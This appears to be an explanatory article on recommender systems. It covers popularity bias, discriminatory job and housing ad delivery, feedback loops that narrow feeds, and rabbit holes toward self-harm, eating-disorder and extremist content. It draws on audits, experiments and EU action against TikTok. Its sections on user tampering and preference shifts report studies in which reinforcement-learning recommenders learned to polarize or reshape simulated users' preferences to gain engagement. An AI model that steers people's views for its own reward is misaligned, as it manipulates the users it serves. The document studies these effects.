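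If a recommender system lists ten news articles in random order and readers like them all equally, they will still click more on the articles near the top, a habit known as position bias. In the model, an article gets β times as many clicks as the one directly below it, other things being equal. If β is 1.2, a value chosen for illustration, the top article gets 20% of the clicks and the bottom one 4%. The system counts each click as a point of popularity. If the order stays the same for 250 readers, the top article will have about 50 points and the bottom one about 10. The system then sorts the articles by popularity, which leaves the top article in place, and the next readers click on it most because of its position. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the top article was five times as appealing as the bottom one.

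A neural ranking model does more than count clicks, but it still has plenty of data on reactions to popular items and little on reactions to obscure ones. If it underestimates the appeal of an obscure song, it rarely recommends it, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake.

The Gini coefficient is a common measure of unequal exposure. It is 0 when all authors get the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single author gets nearly all of it. If three authors each appear once and a fourth appears seven times, it is 0.45. Ye and colleagues found averages above 0.45 for posts by strangers on X, with the greatest inequality in right-leaning feeds. Their calculation leaves out authors who never appeared. Some authors post more often or write better posts, so a high coefficient does not prove popularity bias.

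Companies can also build inequality into a system, or reduce it. X's 2025 code gives the system access to an author's verification status, which users can buy, while its 2026 system boosts some posts by small accounts. Users can sometimes counter unequal exposure too. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) proposes that music listeners coordinate their behaviour so that a streaming service's recommender gives more exposure to emerging artists.

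### Job and housing adverts

Unequal exposure has more serious consequences when the items are jobs or homes. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Facebook's delivery system chooses which members of that audience see the advert. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether the delivery system could discriminate by itself. They ran adverts for various jobs with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies, and 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs. The racial makeup of the audience also varied between housing adverts.

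One of their experiments used pictures so transparent that people saw only a blank space, although software could still read them. Facebook still delivered stereotypically male and female pictures to different audiences. Viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures, so the system must have used the images to predict who would be interested. Adverts with smaller budgets reached a smaller share of women, probably because other advertisers were paying more to reach them.

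Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared adverts for pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different existing workforces. They did this to separate skew in delivery from differences in who is suited to each job. For example, Domino's and Instacart both advertised for delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers were mostly men and Instacart's more often women. Facebook delivered the Domino's advert to a larger share of men. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that the skew is not an unavoidable result of automated delivery.

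In June 2022, the US Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed that housing adverts would no longer use a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an advert with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts the advert's bids if the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race. The settlement required the gap to be no more than 10% by the end of 2023 for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. Meta said it would also use the system for job and credit adverts.

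*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's mitigation system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget bought less exposure. The settlement's metric is the balance of an advert's audience, which a company can improve by showing the advert to fewer people in the better-served group.

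Court oversight of the agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Federal enforcement had already become less likely in April 2025, when the president ordered US agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. These rules matter here because an automated delivery system can produce unequal audiences without anyone intending it.

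### Could unequal interest explain it?

The main objection to all these findings is that a recommender is supposed to treat people and items differently. If more men than women want to work in the lumber industry, or if one musician is better than another, accurate predictions will lead to unequal exposure.

Randomly assigning people to ranked and unranked feeds can show that ranking causes a difference, but not whether it does so by responding to users' interests. Sock-puppet accounts rule out the account holder's own choices as a cause, but not the influence of other users. Paired job adverts come closer to settling the question because they can rule out differences in qualifications, but men might still be more interested than women in working for a particular employer, such as Domino's.

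The most direct test of interest is to show items to a random sample of people, regardless of what the recommender predicts. If men and women who are shown the same job advert at random are equally likely to apply, then a difference in interest cannot justify showing it mostly to men. To test quality, researchers can run the same ranking several times from different random starting orders. A better article should tend to rise in every run, not only in those where it has a lucky start. Platforms are best placed to run such tests on live systems, but users get worse recommendations while the test lasts.

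Even when a recommender shows items at random, people's responses reflect their current interests. Women who have rarely seen adverts for lumber jobs may be less likely to apply for these jobs, and a recommender that learns from their behaviour would treat the result of past exclusion as a preference.

### Fairness to users and to creators

Whether an unequal outcome is unfair also depends on the definition of fairness. Baumann distinguishes group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups such as women and men, from individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Group fairness has several definitions. Equal exposure requires a job advert to reach the same share of women as of men, while equal opportunity requires this only among people who would want the job.

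Suppose an advertiser can afford to show a job ad to 60 people from a group of 100 women and 100 men. In this group, 20 women and 40 men would want the job, and the system can identify them perfectly.

| Goal | Interested women reached | Other women reached | Interested men reached | Interested people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach as many interested people as possible | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
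| Equal exposure | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Equal exposure and equal opportunity | 15 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The first row satisfies equal opportunity, because every interested person sees the advert, but it reaches 40% of men and only 20% of women. The second reaches 30% of each group, but 10 interested men don't see the advert, while all interested women do. The third satisfies both definitions by reaching 75% of the interested people in each group, but 15 people who would have wanted the job don't see the advert. That may be acceptable if women's lower interest results from past exclusion.

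Creators can also have competing claims to exposure, because fairness can mean equal exposure or exposure in proportion to the appeal of their work. Both can conflict with giving each user the best available recommendation. Suppose 100 listeners will each hear one song, and each has a 50% chance of enjoying musician A's song and a 45% chance of enjoying musician B's. Giving each listener the best recommendation would play A's song to all 100, while equal exposure would give each musician 50 plays and proportional exposure would give A about 53 and B about 47.

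| Rule | Plays for A | Plays for B | Expected number of listeners who enjoy their song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best song for each listener | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| In proportion to appeal | 53 | 47 | 47.7 |
| Equal exposure | 50 | 50 | 47.5 |

If the platform always chooses the best song for each listener, B's song is never recommended, even though it is only slightly less appealing. Equal exposure avoids this but reduces the number of enjoyable plays from 50 to 47.5. If only 10% of listeners would enjoy B's song, equal exposure would reduce that number from 50 to 30, and proportional exposure would reduce it to about 43. A platform that wants to protect new musicians therefore has to decide how much worse it is willing to make its recommendations for listeners, which it cannot determine from engagement data.

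## Feedback loops and changes in users' preferences

Recommendations shape what people do, and their behaviour becomes the next training data. This feedback loop can keep a popular article at the top of a list, and it can also occur within one person's feed. Critics often blame feedback loops for narrowing people's interests, but "narrowing" can mean three different things. Suppose that someone who likes cooking and football equally ends up with a feed almost entirely about cooking.

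- The system's estimate of the person has narrowed if it now predicts that they much prefer cooking.
- The person's exposure has narrowed, because they see little football, whatever they would like to see.
- The person's preferences have changed if they would now choose cooking over football when offered both. If the recommendations caused the change, it is a preference shift.

Each of these can happen without the others. A system that correctly predicts a 51% chance of a click on cooking and 49% on football will show only cooking if it always shows the topic with the higher chance. A music service that introduces someone to jazz can change their preferences by broadening them. The remedies also differ. Showing more football can correct a wrong estimate, but it may not help someone who has stopped caring about football.

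### A lopsided feed without a lopsided user

The Pólya urn, a model from probability theory, shows how a feed can become lopsided by chance. In this example, a person's click log starts with one click on cooking and one on football. The system picks each video's topic at random, in proportion to past clicks. The person likes both topics equally and clicks on every video.

The first video is about cooking with probability 1/2. If it is, the log then has two cooking clicks and one football click, so the next video is about cooking with probability 2/3. The chance of two cooking videos in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two football videos are equally likely, and so is one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of n videos that includes k cooking videos has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

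P(k cooking videos out of n) = 1/(n + 1)

for every k from 0 to n. After 99 videos, a feed with no cooking at all is exactly as likely as one with 50 cooking videos. In the long run, cooking's share settles at a number that is uniformly random between 0 and 1. There is a 50% chance that one of the topics ends up with more than three quarters of the feed, and a 20% chance that one ends up with more than 90%.

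If the system always shows the topic with more clicks, it settles on one topic immediately. The two topics start tied at one click each, so the system picks one at random. The person clicks it, which makes the count 2 to 1. The system never shows the other topic after that, so it can't catch up.

The system wrongly treats clicks as preferences without considering how often the person had a chance to click. When it picks topics in proportion to clicks, both topics keep appearing, and dividing each topic's clicks by the number of times it was shown would reveal that the person likes them equally. But if it always picks the topic with more clicks, the log gets no new data on the other topic, so no analysis of the log could reveal that the person likes both equally. Ranking models avoid the crudest form of this mistake because they predict the chance that a person will click on an item they see.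 They still learn little, though, about items that candidate retrieval never passes to them.

Real systems can react strongly to weak signals. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) reports that differences of 3 to 60 seconds in watch time produced large and persistent changes in later recommendations. The viewers were simulated, so the changes must have been in the system's estimates, not in anyone's preferences.

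### When interest feeds on itself

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) allows a person's preferences to change, whereas the urn model keeps them fixed. The paper uses "filter bubble" to mean a system's selection of limited content and "echo chamber" to mean the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interests.

In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a person's interest in an item is a number. An interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click, 1 means 73%, and −1 means 27%. In the basic case, the interest rises by a small step when the person clicks on the item and falls by the same step when they ignore it. At an interest of 1, it therefore rises on average by 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 steps each time the item is shown, and at −1 it falls by 0.46 steps, so both likes and dislikes tend to grow stronger. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate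 if they move arbitrarily far from where they started, and prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the system never stops showing the item.

They then simulated five recommenders that each chose 5 items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of them soon narrowed both the recommendations and the person's strongest interests to five items. The fifth, which recommended at random, also changed the person's interests, but much more slowly. A recommender that knew the person's exact interests changed them faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, so greater accuracy did not protect the user. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool, which lets a system limit how often it shows any one item.

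These results depend on how people react to repetition. In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies the person's interest by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, ten showings multiply the interest by 2.6. If people get a little bored each time, so that k is −0.1, ten showings shrink it to 35% of its original level, and no choice of recommendations can make it grow without limit. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a model in which opinions drift the most among users who passively accept recommendations, and users can limit the drift by adapting their behaviour.

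### The next click and the long run

A recommender can change people's preferences whatever its objective, but only some objectives reward it for doing so. Suppose that someone clicks on 30% of gardening videos and 10% of conspiracy videos, but after watching ten conspiracy videos they would click on 50% of them. Over 100 videos, the expected totals are:

Gardening only: 100 × 0.30 = 30 clicks

Conspiracy only: 10 × 0.10 + 90 × 0.50 = 46 clicks

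A system trained on the next click would show gardening every time, because 30% is more than 10%. A system trained on total clicks could gain by showing conspiracy videos, even though it would get fewer clicks at first. The gain comes only after 20 videos, so the incentive depends on how far into the future the training objective counts clicks.

Engineers can train for long-term reward with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts towards those that lead to more total reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that YouTube and Meta have both done notable work on using it for recommendations.

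A system trained on the next click has no incentive to change the user, because later clicks do not count towards its reward, but it can still do so by accident. If the user initially clicked on 31% of conspiracy videos, the system would show those videos for that reason alone, and the user would change just as much as if the system had an incentive to change them.

Training on short-term reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple game. In each round, a learner could "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should defect, and with ordinary training nearly all did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced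 the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners began to cooperate, although each still trained only on its immediate reward, because the selection process favoured those that happened to benefit from their own earlier choices.

In a simulated news recommender, a selection process that made predictions more accurate also changed users' interests faster and further. If a company trains models on immediate engagement but chooses between versions by how many users return over several months, that choice is also a selection process. It could favour versions that change users, even if nobody at the company intends it.

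Krueger and colleagues also point out that a recommender can change who uses a platform without changing any user's preferences. If inflammatory posts drive moderate users away, the remaining users may be easier to predict. A platform that looked only at averages across users could mistake this departure for a change in individual users' preferences.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a version of the problem that looks deliberate, though their definition does not require the system to have intentions. A system can learn user tampering if its recommendations can influence a user's opinions and that influence can increase its reward. It exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on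 preferences.

The researchers trained a reinforcement learning system to recommend 30 political articles to each of five types of simulated user. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They also assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

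For left-wing users, the system learned to start with left-wing and centrist articles, which helped it identify the user's type. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session. These attracted few clicks but pushed the user further left. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which now attracted more clicks. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrist users did not become polarized in the model, so the system showed them what they already liked.

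A simple alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Avoiding tampering would therefore have reduced engagement only slightly in this simulation, but training still produced tampering each time the researchers repeated it. Training chatbots on user feedback could create a similar incentive.

### Manipulation or learning?

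People also change their preferences for good reasons, so a recommender that kept those preferences fixed would serve them poorly. Krueger and colleagues give the example of changes that result from good arguments or evidence, and note that removing a system's incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them.

Carroll and colleagues propose measuring preference shifts against reference points, including the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call shifts under random recommendations "natural". They then ask how much the user would have valued the recommended items under each set of preferences. The table shows the results for simulated users, whose choices became more predictable if their preferences moved in certain directions.

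| Training objective | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-term engagement produced the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have found worthless. Training on the next choice shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by 30%. It worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the true rules of the simulation with a model of users trained on past choices, which is all a real company would have.

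Comparing users' current preferences with their initial ones, or with those they would have developed under a random feed, doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Someone who has come to love jazz has moved away from their initial preferences, and a random feed reflects whatever people upload most. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation.

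Investigators can also ask whether the system chose its recommendations because of their effect on the person's preferences, and whether the person would accept how the change came about if they understood it. If the system chose them for that effect and the person would object to the method, it is reasonable to call the change manipulation. Coming to like jazz by listening to it is learning, whereas coming to believe a false headline because it keeps appearing is a harm. That harm is accidental rather than manipulation if the system was only predicting the next click.

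Even users' own judgement does not settle whether a change in their preferences is good. After the change, they will judge it by their new preferences, and beforehand they may not know what they would be missing.

### When a penalty for harm has no effect

Another way to protect users is to penalize the recommender for harm directly. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show that this can fail badly. In their model, the recommender never shows harmful items. But users who reject its suggestions look elsewhere, and some of what they choose there is harmful. The recommender tries to maximize

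P(click) − λ · P(harm), where P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) · h

Here λ is the size of the penalty, and h is the probability that an item the user chooses elsewhere is harmful. If preferences are fixed, the recommender cannot affect h, so it can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. The recommendations that maximize clicks are therefore optimal however large λ is.

If recommendations change preferences, they can also change h. Suppose that a violent thriller has a 70% chance of a click, a comedy has a 65% chance, and h is 20%. With fixed preferences, the probability of harm is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% for the thriller and 0.35 × 0.20 = 7% for the comedy, so the thriller is both more likely to be clicked and less likely to cause harm. But if regularly watching thrillers raises h to 40%, the thriller's probability of harm rises to 12%. With λ = 2, the comedy then scores 0.51 and the thriller 0.46.

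Chee and colleagues' method for choosing recommendations accounts for how each adjustment would change the user's eventual preferences. An obvious alternative is to find the best recommendations for the user's current preferences, calculate how those recommendations would change the preferences, and repeat. They prove that this can produce a result arbitrarily far from the best one, because each round treats preferences as fixed while choosing recommendations and so ignores the penalty.

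They compared the methods in simulations based on real film ratings, counting a film as harmful if an online parental guide rated any aspect of it as "severe", which is a weak measure of harm. For science fiction films, the probability of harm was 3.7% with their method and 5.5% with the repeated approach, and the probability of a click was 81% and 74% respectively. For fantasy films, the two methods performed about equally well. The repeated approach can therefore fail badly in theory, but does not always do so in practice.

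### Evidence from real users

The main objection to this research is that it relies on simulated users whose reactions the researchers chose. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the polarization that their system exploited, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately created a setting in which a recommender does better by changing users' preferences. Using real data does not fully solve the problem. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) starts its simulation from real records of people's choices, but its simulated users then choose according to fixed rules. These simulations show what recommenders could do to people who react in certain ways, but not how common such people are.

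D'Ignazi and colleagues partly address the objection, because they measured people's behaviour before simulating it. They used the choices of 432 people to set up their model and tested its predictions on 1,534 others. The personalized ranking with a bonus for highlights increased left- and right-leaning readers' clicks on extreme articles from their own side by about 20% compared with a shared ranking based only on clicks. Simulated and actual levels of extremism correlated at 0.88 across topics and ranking methods. However, each participant saw only one list per topic, so this was a change in exposure, not a long-term change in anyone's preferences.

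Feedback loops also affect live systems. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that when a company tests a new model on a few users, the old model still shapes most users' behaviour and therefore most future training data. The experiment on X published in *Nature* found lasting changes in which accounts people followed. Field studies of YouTube provide evidence on what real viewers see.

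The clearest field evidence of a feedback loop comes from a campaign urging users to go to bed. For a week in 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users ran videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted these videos for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once they had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Only 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. Even so, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks afterwards.

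Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and so had rarely shown them celebrity videos. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system began recommending more of these videos. On this account, the feedback loop had hidden an existing preference, and the campaign changed the system's estimate of that preference rather than the preference itself.

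The researchers support this explanation with evidence on which kinds of videos and users the campaign affected most, but they did not observe preferences directly. The videos might also have made some people more interested in celebrities. To distinguish the two explanations, the platform could have shown both groups the same random selection of celebrity videos after the campaign. The group that received the boost would have watched more of these videos if the campaign had created new preferences, whereas both groups would have responded the same way if only the system's estimate had changed.

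## Rabbit holes and repeated exposure to harmful content

A feedback loop that narrows someone's feed to cooking videos does little harm, but the same process could fill a teenager's feed with videos about self-harm or a voter's with extremist politics. People often use four terms for these outcomes interchangeably, although each implies a different claim and needs different evidence.

| Term | Meaning | Test |
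|---|---|---|
| Rabbit hole | A run of recommendations that grows narrower or more harmful as the user keeps watching | Compare an account's early recommendations with its later ones |
| Filter bubble | A feed that lacks certain material because the system predicts that the person won't engage with it | Compare the person's feed with one that is not personalized |
| Echo chamber | A community whose members mostly hear from people who agree with them | Check whether members still hear only one side when no recommender is involved |
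| Radicalization | A change in a person's beliefs towards extremism | Randomly assign people to different recommendations and compare their beliefs afterwards |

Jiang and colleagues used "echo chamber" for an effect on a single person, but the social meaning is more common.

Each of these can occur without the others. A carpenter can go down a rabbit hole of increasingly specialized videos about joints and become better at carpentry. A feed can leave out one side of politics from the first day without narrowing over time. Members of a private chat group can radicalize one another without a recommender.

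Definitions of a rabbit hole also differ over whether the content has to become more extreme. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes a rabbit hole as a stream of content that gets narrower and only sometimes more extreme. A researcher who looks only for increasingly extreme content would miss a feed that narrows to one upsetting subject while the videos get no worse.

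### How harmless videos could add up

Moderators usually judge one video at a time. A "what I eat in a day" video, in which someone lists their meals, breaks no rule, and most viewers soon forget it. But for a person with an eating disorder, seeing hundreds of these videos could make severe dieting look normal and crowd out anything that might take their mind off food.

A simple model shows how small effects could accumulate. Suppose that each sad video lowers a viewer's mood by one unit, and that 1% of the accumulated effect wears off with every video they watch, sad or not. In the long run:

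average effect = share of sad videos ÷ fraction that wears off per video

The effect settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 units if 5% of the feed is sad, and at 50 units if half of it is. For someone who recovers half as fast, the 50 units become 100. These numbers are invented, and real effects may not add up this simply. People may get used to sad videos, and some may feel less alone when they hear others describe the same struggles.

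If depressed people linger on such videos more than others do, personalization also tends to concentrate the videos on them. A platform-wide average doesn't show this concentration. Sad videos would account for 1% of all views if they made up 1% of everyone's feed, or if they made up half the feed of one user in fifty and none of anyone else's.

A recommender can also be slow to adjust when a user's mood changes. "Luis", a student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told researchers for Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) that his feed stayed sad after he had recovered from a low period. He estimated that about 80% of it had related to mental health when he felt low.

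The best-known case of harm is that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died from an act of self-harm in 2017. A coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm, according to Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). A Meta spokesperson told the inquest that the posts were "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. The case suggests that a feed can contribute to serious harm even when most of its posts are about other things, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

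### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the law. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that this repetition can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

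The finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission could then drop the case or confirm the breach and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission had already issued preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 on addictive design and on the protection of minors.

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials told journalists they had deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules. The officials obtained internal documents and examined roughly 20,000 videos, with help from specialists in mental health and system design. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

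The Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender could lead people into rabbit holes. TikTok had not ignored the subject. Its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola analyses, calls it "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing can affect well-being even when every video follows the rules. But Isola identifies several gaps:

- TikTok gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, so a reader can't tell how it rated rabbit holes.
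- It says little about what users see after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.
- Its main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. The assessment does not say how much repetition is too much.
- It supports the medium rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so those figures can't show whether it works.

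The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Officials said that dispersion does not diversify the feed enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, reports that the button is weak, according to the Commission, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's request to see less of something.

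The Commission therefore wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations and to rely more on explicit preferences. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm and user controls that are easier to find. Viewing time doesn't distinguish a person who can't look away from a distressing video from one who enjoys it, so ignoring it would solve that problem. But this may not be enough, because explicit signals such as likes may have a similar effect. "Francis", a student in the Philippines, told Amnesty International that liking a single sad video could turn his whole feed sad.

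TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

### Amnesty's tests with teenage accounts

Amnesty International, a human rights organization, had published two audits of the For You feed before the Commission's announcement and, unlike the Commission, had described its methods.

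For the 2023 audit, Amnesty and its technical partners set up 40 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds, half in the US and half in Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. Each ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. The accounts followed four scripts with different levels of interest in mental health, rewatching videos with certain terms or hashtags and skipping the rest. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were both related to the subject and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as accounts with no such interest received. Reviewers also checked 540 videos by hand, and the share they judged potentially harmful rose steadily from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth, the pattern used to identify a rabbit hole.

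Researchers who scrolled by hand reached potentially harmful content faster. On an account in the Philippines, 58% of videos from the twelfth minute onwards were potentially harmful. However, Amnesty defined this category broadly, to cover posts about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide that could harm a young person with existing mental health problems. Many of these posts might not trouble anyone else.

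In the summer of 2025, a researcher repeated the manual test with three accounts posing as 13-year-olds in France. The researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Sad videos appeared in all three feeds within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any interest. Within 20 minutes, almost everything in the feeds was about mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared in all three feeds within three hours. TikTok says it breaks up runs of similar videos, but Amnesty International found no sign of this in the test.

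The team then used 12 automated accounts to measure the response more precisely. Some watched only harmless videos, as a baseline. The others watched the first 150 to 393 videos in the viewing history of one of the manual accounts, each for as long as that account had. After a 30-minute wait, the researchers collected 201 recommendations per account without watching any of them, so that collecting the data did not change the feed. They counted a video as sad or depressive only if the reviewers agreed that it was.

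| | Sad videos in the copied history | Sad videos in the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Lower exposure | 4.9% | almost 13% |
| Higher exposure | 7.6% | 16% |

Amnesty International concludes that TikTok multiplies the share of sad content, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the account had skipped most of the other videos. Suppose an account watches ten 30-second sad videos twice each and skips 190 others after two seconds. The sad videos are 5% of what it was shown but 61% of its viewing time, so a rise from 5% to 13% would be a fairly restrained response to the account's apparent interest. It would still be a bad outcome for a depressed 13-year-old, and dispersion is supposed to prevent it.

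The effect was weaker for self-harm videos, but accounts that had watched more of them still received more. Depressive and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of an automated account's recommendations, far less than in the manual tests. Some videos in the original history had disappeared by then, and a real phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did. Amnesty also acknowledges that 12 accounts is a small sample.

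### Eating disorders

For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up eight TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds in four countries. Over half an hour, the accounts paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. The first eating-disorder content appeared within eight minutes. Half the accounts had "loseweight" in their usernames, and these received more harmful videos than the others. TikTok objected that the researchers had not separated harmful videos from positive ones, such as stories of recovery.

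Reset.Tech's *Not Just Algorithms*, an Australian audit, used a narrower category, counting only content that promoted eating disorders. It compared three platforms using fake accounts, set up as 16-year-olds, that researchers had primed to show an interest in the subject.

| Platform | Recommended content that promoted eating disorders | Reported posts that the platform removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 0% | 15.5% of 110 |
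| Instagram | 23% | 6.3% of 175 |
| X | 67% | 6.0% of 100 |

TikTok left up most of the posts that the researchers reported, yet none of its recommendations promoted eating disorders. A platform can evidently keep such material out of a teenager's feed even when its moderators fail to remove it. The result is consistent with the Commission's case, which concerns milder videos that would not count as promoting an eating disorder.

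Fake accounts can only imitate people with eating disorders, so Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) studied real users in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* They examined about a million videos that TikTok had shown over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders received more than four times as many dieting videos, and about 44 times as many videos that the researchers classed as toxic eating-disorder content. The study shows that the people at greatest risk get the most exposure, but not that the videos caused their disorders, because people who already had one may have watched more of them.

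### Did YouTube radicalize its viewers?

The debate about political rabbit holes has mostly focused on YouTube. An influential early study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020), compared mainstream media channels with three increasingly extreme groups of channels, the most extreme being the white-nationalist "Alt-right". Using more than 72 million comments, the study found that many people who commented on Alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder ones.

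A rabbit hole would produce that pattern, but so would people seeking out stronger material on their own. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also collected more than two million recommendations in 2019. Videos from the middle group were easy to reach from the mildest group. Alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. These recommendations were not based on anyone's viewing history, and the data could not show whether viewers followed them.

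*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys with the browsing records of 1,181 Americans in 2020. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers of these channels tended to have high racial and gender resentment scores beforehand, and they often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for extremist videos, and rarely followed them.

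This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was leading large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremism in 2020. It is weaker evidence about the few who watched a lot of extremist content, since 0.6% of the sample is about seven people. It also cannot show how they first found the channels they subscribed to. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so earlier viewers may have had a different experience.

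In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) tried to separate the viewer's choices from the recommender's influence. They started several bots with the same watch history, copied from a real user. One bot then watched the videos the user went on to watch, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. If, for example, 40% of the user's later viewing was highly partisan, compared with 25% of a rule-following bot's, the user's own choices would account for the extra 15 percentage points.

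On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while homepage recommendations took longer to adjust.

None of these studies measured whether recommendations changed anyone's beliefs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (*PNAS*). They built a video site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The site offered some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, including sequences designed to imitate a rabbit hole. The recommendations influenced what people watched but had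 little effect on their views about policies such as gun control and the minimum wage. Experiments lasting a single session can't rule out an effect that takes months, or a large effect on a few people.

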